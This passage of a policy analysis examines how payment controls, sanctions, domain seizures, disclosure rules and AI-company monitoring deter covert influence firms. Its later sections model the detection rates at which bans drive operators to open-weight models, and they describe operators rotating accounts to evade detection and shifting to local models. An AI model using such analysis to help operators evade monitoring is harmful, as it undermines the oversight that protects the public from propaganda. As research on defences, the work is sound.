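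Web addresses were easy to replace. One registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had supplied almost 40% of those in the sample, but a seller could buy a new one elsewhere for as little as a dollar. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods, and they were much harder to replace because few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers and a new account took time to arrange.

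Trademark owners then began targeting the sellers' accounts. An investigator bought something with a credit card, and the transaction record identified the seller's bank. The trademark owner complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank or exclude it from the network. The bank usually closed the account. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found that all but a handful of these accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

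Sellers could lose a lot of money when their accounts were closed. Banks often held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, so a seller with sales of $1 million a month could have about $600,000 held back at that point.

Accounts closed quickly, but most sellers kept selling. McCoy and colleagues tracked what happened after complaints about 48 accounts. In 33 cases the seller's next successful sale went through a different bank, in five it went through the same bank, and in ten (21%) the researchers could not complete another purchase. The equivalent figure was 18% after accounts closed without a known complaint.

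The results differed between software and drug sellers. Among software sellers, purchases failed after six of 16 closures of targeted accounts (38%), compared with 18% for accounts without complaints. Among drug sellers, they failed after only four of 32 (13%), below the 18% for accounts without complaints. The software campaign had pursued every seller and every replacement account, and one participant in a Russian forum wrote that all the software programs had closed. The samples are small, and some purchases may have failed only because a seller had recognized an investigator.

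The surviving sellers adapted. Some drug sellers demanded identity documents, which deterred real customers as well as investigators, and one affiliate reported completing only about 10% of orders. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that had complained. By 2016, payment companies serving counterfeiters were sharing blacklists to filter out test purchases, according to McCoy (2016).

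Like the spam sellers, engagement sellers need an easy way for many strangers to pay them, and an investigator can find out where the money goes in both cases by placing a small order. But today's engagement sellers depend on cryptocurrency, while spam sellers who tried Bitcoin in 2012 had little success because ordinary shoppers didn't use it. There is also no equivalent of Visa that can fine Heleket or cut it off.

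The comparison fails for a full-service firm with a few large clients. If six clients each pay $500,000 a year, the firm can invoice them and never process a card payment. An investigator would have to pose as a rich client, as undercover reporters did with Team Jorge. Rich clients will also tolerate inconvenience that would stop someone from buying pills. Closing the retailers' accounts could still make the firm's fake accounts more expensive, but in the earlier example a tenfold rise in their purchase price added only 18% to the weekly cost of running them.

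### Sanctions on the Social Design Agency

The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023 for its part in the Doppelgänger campaign. The United States followed in March 2024 (U.S. Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts*, 2024). Sanctions freeze a firm's property in the country that imposes them and forbid people there to do business with it. The sanctions on the agency did not affect its income from the Russian government.

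The sanctions also failed to stop the agency's advertising. Kyiv Post reports that Meta earned the estimated $338,000 from the agency's advertisements between August 2023, the month after the EU sanctions, and November 2024, or about $21,000 a month. In the summer of 2022, before any of these sanctions, the agency had spent at least $16,000 a month. Both figures are incomplete, so they don't prove that spending rose, but they provide no evidence that sanctions reduced it.

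A bank or platform usually enforces sanctions by checking its customers' names against a list. The agency was on the list, but it advertised through fake accounts and paid for some of the advertisements with credit cards from US financial institutions. Meta could also have checked the advertisements themselves, since outside researchers had identified thousands of them.

The operators used similar methods to buy web addresses, according to the affidavit. They bought some with cards that US banks had issued to an American company with employees in Russia, and others with cryptocurrency, which the FBI traced to a Russian man it calls Konstantin. Unlike the Latvian analysts, the FBI could get an exchange's private records, so pooled wallets did not stop it. But when agents interviewed Konstantin in March 2024, he said he exchanged money for strangers and did not know where it came from.

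The agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, knew about the US sanctions. On the day the Treasury announced them, FBI agents told one of his relatives, an American citizen, who later confirmed discussing them with him. The affidavit alleges that six weeks after the announcement, the operation used the name of an invented customer to move a web address to another US company, which automatically renewed the lease.

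Earlier sanctions on a cryptocurrency exchange may not have cut off the agency's leaders either. crypto.news' *OFAC sanctions two pro-Kremlin supporters with Garantex ties* reports that Gambashidze or the head of the agency's partner company Structura, or both, had received money from Garantex, which the United States sanctioned in 2022. The payments may have come before those sanctions, so they are weaker evidence than the advertisements.

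Sanctions may matter more when the agency needs foreigners to take its money knowingly. The founders of its proposed Israeli institute might have had trouble explaining their salaries to a bank. The agency seems never to have set up the institute, but we don't know whether this was the reason. The agency still had staff in May 2026, when Britain sanctioned 49 of them.

The agency counted publicity about countermeasures as a success. One internal document lists 15 publications about Doppelgänger by news outlets, Meta and others as evidence that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project".

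### Replacing 32 seized web addresses

On September 4, 2024, the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 of Doppelgänger's web addresses. It could do this without proving that the articles were false, because the copied newspaper logos broke trademark law and sending money from abroad to buy US web services for the agency, which was under sanctions, counted as money laundering. Without the sanctions, prosecutors would not have had the money laundering ground.

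US prosecutors could also act quickly, because they can seize a web address before proving a crime in court (Boyle, Pustilnik and Drell, 2025, *When DOJ Comes for Your Domain*). They may be able to seize even an address bought from a foreign registrar, because the company that manages all addresses with the same ending, such as .com, may be American.

DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified 12 replacement sites, most of which were online within 24 hours of the seizures. Doppelganger's operators kept the old names with new endings such as .cc and .so, and copied over articles from as far back as March 2022. A month later the sites were publishing at about the same rate as before. Eleven of the 12 used Namecheap, a US company from which the operation had bought addresses before.

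The 12 new addresses would have cost $120 at $10 each, while the government's affidavit ran to 277 pages. Unlike a real newspaper, Doppelgänger's fake newspaper sites had no regular readers to lose when their addresses changed. People reached them mostly through links in social media posts and advertisements, and the next post could link to the new address.

The seizure may still have had some effect. DFRLab found replacements for fewer than half of the seized addresses, although it could have missed some. The operators reused the old sites' Google Analytics account numbers, which made it easy for investigators to link the new sites to the old ones. DFRLab found no evidence of widespread engagement with the replacements on social media, but many of the X accounts that promoted them had already lost access to the platform, so this can't be credited to the seizure.

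The Doppelganger operators kept buying new web addresses after the EU sanctions. Eight of the 32 websites' addresses dated from 2024, at least five months after the sanctions, according to CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites*.

The companies that connected the sites to the internet may have been harder to replace. Qurium (2024) reported that Doppelgänger used British-registered companies to keep setting up new internet providers inside large European data centers. These providers relied on a few larger networks with a presence in Germany. Pressure on those networks could affect many sites at once, but no one has tested how quickly the operators could replace them.

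### Foreign-agent and advertising rules

Sanctions apply to people a government has already identified, while disclosure laws require people to identify themselves. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires most people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign client to register and report what the client pays them. A covert firm that complied would give up the secrecy it was selling.

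A Moscow firm's American partners can't safely ignore American law, even if the firm can. The 2024 indictment over Tenet Media, an American video company that RT secretly funded, accused two RT employees of conspiring to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act and to launder money. The employees remained out of reach in Russia, but Tenet closed within days, after RT had already had ten months of videos from it. The indictment had a much stronger effect than the seizure of web addresses, probably because Tenet was an American company with founders and well-known commentators, and could not move to a new address overnight.

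Platforms also have disclosure rules for political advertising. Meta requires anyone who buys political advertisements in the United States to provide an official ID and a US mailing address. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* nevertheless found scammers among the largest buyers in 2025. ProPublica identified eight deceptive networks that had placed more than 160,000 advertisements about elections and social issues on over 340 Facebook pages. Meta removed some of them but did not stop the networks from opening new pages. These networks mostly sought people's money, but an influence firm could use the same weaknesses.

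Advertisers can get past the controls even when they use their own names. Fortune (2023) reported that nine paid posts from Moldova's Shor Party ran on Facebook after the United States sanctioned the party in October 2022. Meta removed most of them within a week, but the party's leader, Ilan Shor, bought another the following January.

Meta went further in October 2025 and stopped selling political advertisements in the EU, where new transparency rules were taking effect. This should stop parties that label their advertisements honestly. But the Social Design Agency had already been discussing advertisements that were less political more than a year earlier. When social media companies began blocking its sites, it also proposed posting 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany, which required no payment to a platform.

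### How much each kind of firm stands to lose

Whether these measures deter a firm depends on what it earns from covert work and what it loses when somebody intervenes. If covert work brings in a profit of π a month and each interruption costs *L*, the work stops being worthwhile when the monthly chance of an interruption exceeds

$$q = \frac{\pi}{L}$$

The figures in the next table are invented. The retail seller takes in $10,000 a month, half of it profit. An exchange freezes $2,500 of its money, and the seller loses two weeks' profit and spends $100 on new accounts. The registered marketing agency makes $60,000 a month in profit, only a fifth of it from covert campaigns. Its bank freezes $150,000. The agency loses two months' profit while it looks for another bank, and it pays lawyers $30,000. The state contractor loses 12 web addresses and some staff time.

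| Firm | Monthly profit from covert work | Cost of an interruption | Chance at which covert work stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail seller | $5,000 | $5,100 | 98% a month |
| Registered marketing agency | $12,000 | $300,000 | 4% a month |
| State contractor | $50,000 | $1,000 | Would take 50 seizures a month |

The marketing agency has the most to lose because an interruption also stops its ordinary business. Even if the bank eventually returned the $150,000, an 8% monthly chance of interruption would be enough to make covert work unprofitable. The agency also has named directors whom prosecutors can charge and honest clients who may leave. A retail seller can reopen under another name, and it has no legitimate business to protect because nearly everything it sells breaks a platform's rules.

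An agency should therefore be the easiest to deter, but it is the hardest to detect from its payments, because an invoice for a covert campaign can look just like one for ordinary marketing. A state contractor can be well known and still hard to deter. Governments have known the Social Design Agency's name, founder and methods for years, and its client still pays it.

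## Can AI companies deny these firms useful models?

An AI company can ban an influence firm from its models, but the ban hurts the firm only if it has no alternative that is nearly as good. Going back to human writers would cost several times as much. Running an open-weight model may cost almost the same, and no company can withdraw a model that the firm has already downloaded. In 2023 Musser worked out how much monitoring would cost a propagandist with and without an open-weight alternative.

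### What a ban costs

Let λ be the probability that the company detects the firm from any one output, and *P* the cost to the firm of each detection. Musser assumed that a banned operator needs between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time to get going again, which averages $6.84 at the Russian troll factories' wages. Bans therefore add *P*λ to the expected cost of each output. If *p*₁ is the monitored model's usable-output rate and *p*₂ is the open-weight model's, the firm's cheapest post costs

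$$C = \min\left(\frac{w}{L},\ \frac{1}{p_1}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC + P\lambda\right),\ \frac{1}{p_2}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\right)$$

These are, in order, the costs of human writing, the monitored model and the open-weight model. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier calculation of writing costs. The firm's useless outputs also count toward detection, because the company sees them.

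Musser first supposed that no open-weight model was available. If the company detected fewer than about 0.1% of outputs, monitoring hardly affected the operator's costs. Between 0.1% and 1%, monitoring added a real cost, but the model was still worth using. At 10%, the operator had no reason to use the model. For a model that produced usable output 75% of the time, the detection rate needed to drive the operator back to human writers averaged 4% across simulations, with 95% of values between 0.9% and 12%.

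### When the firm can download a model

A firm with both kinds of model available should prefer the monitored one as long as

$$P\lambda < \left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_2}$$

The left side is the expected cost of bans per output. The right side is what the firm saves because the better model produces fewer useless outputs.

Suppose running the model and reviewing an output together cost 8.3 cents, as in the 2023 case, and that *p*₁ is 0.95 and *p*₂ is 0.90. The right side is 0.083 × 0.05/0.90, or 0.46 cents. Dividing by $6.84 gives a λ of 0.067%, so the open-weight model becomes cheaper once the company detects about one output in 1,500.

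The table shows the firm's choice at different detection rates. Human writing costs 44 cents a post and the open-weight model 9.2 cents.

| Detection rate | Outputs per ban | Cost per post with the monitored model | Cheapest without an open-weight model | Cheapest with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 8.8 cents | Monitored model | Monitored model |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 9.1 cents | Monitored model | Monitored model |
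| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 cents | Monitored model | Open-weight model |
| 1% | 100 | 15.9 cents | Monitored model | Open-weight model |
| 5% | 20 | 44.7 cents | Human writers | Open-weight model |
| 10% | 10 | 80.7 cents | Human writers | Open-weight model |

Monitoring can therefore move the firm to another model without ending its campaign. Switching costs about half a cent a post, which is $3 for the port operator's 600 posts and $49,000 for 10 million. Without an open-weight model, the firm would have to go back to paying writers, so the best possible monitoring would cost it up to $3.5 million on 10 million posts.

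Musser's own estimate is similar. If the open-weight model performs 90% as well as the monitored one, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Elsewhere Musser gives a maximum of $740,000 for models with usable-output rates of 0.75 and 0.70. This is probably a mistake, because the gap between those models is smaller and the cost should be lower. Averaging over Musser's ranges gives only about $100,000.

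Refusals lower *p*₁, the monitored model's usable-output rate. If the model refused about 5% of the firm's requests, *p*₁ would fall from 0.95 to 0.90. The open-weight model would then be just as good for the firm, even if the company never banned anyone.

The cost of setting up an open-weight model can keep a small firm on a monitored one for longer. Musser considered two versions of an example in which a firm spends $600 to adapt an open-weight model. The firm needed roughly 130,000 outputs in one version and 250,000 in the other to make the expense worthwhile. For a campaign of 600 posts, it would be much cheaper to use a monitored model and accept an occasional ban.

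### How often do companies detect misuse?

No AI company publishes λ, but it can be roughly estimated from two of Anthropic's cases. The French agency LKM published at least 8,913 articles through an operation that Anthropic traced to one account. If LKM used Claude for all of them and Anthropic detected the agency once, λ was about 0.01% per article. The firm in the example would switch only at a much higher rate, and LKM was still using Claude when Anthropic banned the agency.

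The operator of the fake-news program in Bangladesh rotated among 29 Claude accounts, partly to avoid detection and partly to get around usage limits. The program produced at least 3,300 headlines, stories and image prompts. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say whether it banned them one at a time. There was at most 0.9 of a ban per 100 outputs if it banned each account separately, and at most 0.03 if it found them all at once. Even 29 separate bans would have cost the operator only about $200 at Musser's average, and probably less at Bangladeshi wages.

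Both figures come from operators whom Anthropic eventually caught. Including firms that it never noticed would lower the average, perhaps by a lot.

A constant λ is also too simple. OpenAI (2025) says its investigations focus on patterns of behavior rather than isolated interactions with a model, so an operator who makes thousands of similar requests may stand out more than one who asks for a single comment a week. A company also learns from each ban, whereas in Musser's model every detection resets the process. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts, so it built detection around the way the operation worked. If a first account lasted for 1,000 outputs and each later account lasted half as long as the one before, the operator could never get more than 2,000 outputs in total. Such learning could shut an operator out of one company's models, but not out of an open-weight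 model.

### Where operators go

Anthropic has seen actors move to open models when its safeguards or enforcement caused them too much trouble, its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. He was discussing government surveillance, and the article doesn't give the number of operators who moved. His observation supports Musser's prediction but doesn't show how common the move is among influence firms.

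A refusal can have even less effect than a ban. ChatGPT refused to help plan the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead within about two weeks. The user had already supplied a six-part plan, and the campaign's five main themes broadly followed it, according to OpenAI. Social media platforms may have hindered the campaign more, because the user reported that they removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

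The user's reports mentioned locally run Chinese models and described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal documents. OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams used. If the reports are accurate, the operation already had a replacement for most of what ChatGPT could do for it.

A small open-weight model seems to be enough to produce articles in bulk. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found that the Russian network Storm-1516, which it calls CopyCop, was probably writing articles with two versions of Llama-3-8b on its own computers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the equipment. The network set up at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, including some in Turkish and Swahili, languages it had not used before.

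Recorded Future considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with that of other Russian networks, but most of the AI articles are filler, so this isn't good evidence that small models write persuasively. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's original stories or attracted any mention on social media. The stories that spread typically relied on material such as deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers, and pro-Russian influencers promoted them. For filler, however, *p*₁ and *p*₂ may be almost equal, in which case a firm would gain almost nothing by risking a ban.

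Some operators don't switch models even when switching would be easy. The Chinese contractor that wrote comments about American data centers used ChatGPT, although OpenAI doesn't allow access from China and Chinese open-weight models were available. OpenAI called it "ironic" that the operators used American AI to generate content about American AI, and could not determine why they did. They may have wanted better English or better code, or they may have been used to ChatGPT and settled for what was easy. Musser suggests that a quick ban or refusal might discourage propagandists who settle for what is easy from trying another model.

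### What companies learn from their customers

Monitoring may also let an AI company's investigators see a firm's plans, targets and reports to its client, a benefit that the cost equation leaves out. For example, the Chinese user's status reports described more than 100 tactics, hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI used these details to look for the operation elsewhere on the internet.

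One report mentioned a website that published personal information about dissidents under an unusual title. OpenAI found the same title on a site it had linked to Chinese influence operations in 2024. Another report described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found a 2023 Voice of America story about such a hoax. The online material that OpenAI matched to the reports didn't seem to come from ChatGPT, so the company would have missed the operation if it had searched social media only for its own model's text.

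The Russian operation behind the fake research center in Latin America is a similar case. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the center's published material was original research by local employees. They could have written it without ChatGPT. But the operators' internal reports helped reveal that the operators apparently controlled the center through an invented person called Mia Clark. OpenAI shared information about the case with the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny.

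Companies can also share what they know. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations through its own detection or investigations and the other two through tips. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner and led to the user in the Central African Republic. The other came from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its platform, and led to the Kenyan marketer. A firm that moves from one company that monitors its users to another may therefore gain little protection from detection.

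Meta gave OpenAI a lead that helped uncover another operation. Someone, probably in Russia, was using ChatGPT to write articles for African news sites and posts for Facebook pages presented as African news outlets. Many of the articles were credited to Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a University of Bergen graduate. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched one on an old profile of a law student in St. Petersburg. Meta banned the Facebook pages, and editors who had published the articles could now check where they came from.

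AI companies seem better at identifying firms than at identifying the clients who pay them. LKM's customers remain unconfirmed, and OpenAI did not name the provincial governments behind the Chinese contractor. The Deadshot operation, which Anthropic traced to UAE officials, is an exception.

A detection that becomes public can cost an agency much more than the $6.84 in Musser's model. In the earlier example of payment controls, an interruption cost a registered marketing agency $300,000. If publicity about a ban cost as much, detecting one output in about 900,000 would make human writers cheaper than the monitored model. An agency that expected such a loss would use an open-weight model from the start. LKM used Claude anyway, so it may have thought Anthropic wouldn't find it or exposure would do it little harm.

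Deterring firms conflicts with investigating them. If AI companies banned operators ten times as often, more of those operators would have a reason to run their own models, where the companies can't see them. A company can reduce this problem by watching an operation for a while before banning it, but it keeps supplying the operation in the meantime.

Discovering an operation is most useful while the firm is still building it. BBS Bilisim registered the web address of its fake Malaysian news site in May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers accounts the company banned by August. Anthropic could therefore tell other companies which websites and accounts belonged to the operation before it had gained an audience.

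### Programming and agents

Open-weight models may be a worse substitute for programming than for writing. A firm can throw away a bad comment in a few seconds, but a mistake in a program can ruin everything that depends on it. Suppose a programming job takes 20 steps and all of them must be right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes

$$0.99^{20} = 0.82$$

of its jobs, while one that is right 95% of the time completes only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A gap of four percentage points per step becomes a gap of 46 points per job.

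If each attempt takes $10 of a programmer's time to check and model fees are negligible, a finished job costs about $12 with the better model and $28 with the worse one. The firm would keep using the better model even if the AI company banned it after every attempt and each ban cost the firm $6.84. Losing access to the better model completely would add $16 to the cost of a job, compared with half a cent for a post. These figures are invented, and the gap would shrink if the weaker model could find and fix its own mistakes. The same calculation applies to agents that carry out a long series of actions without help.

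Operators' behavior somewhat supports this. According to Anthropic, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a national surveillance system, but the system ran on local models. BBS Bilisim and the Chinese contractor also used American models for code, while CopyCop apparently runs its own model to write articles. We can't infer much from these cases, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't see the firms that use open-weight models to write code.

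Safeguards may also work less well for code. A request to insult a dissident is easy to recognize, while a request for a tool that manages many accounts could come from an ordinary advertising agency. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude refused explicit profiling and propaganda requests from two Iranian surveillance units but did not refuse many of their requests for surveillance software. Companies may therefore be least likely to refuse the work that is hardest to move to an open-weight model.

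This advantage may not last. None of the influence or surveillance operations in Anthropic's report used Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. An open-weight model only has to match the weaker Claude models those operators used, even if Anthropic's best models remain far ahead.

An AI company also has to act before the firm finishes its software. In Mali, Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further design work but could not switch off the surveillance system. BBS Bilisim probably still has the dashboards it built with Claude Code, though it will need a programmer or another model to repair them when X changes its defenses.
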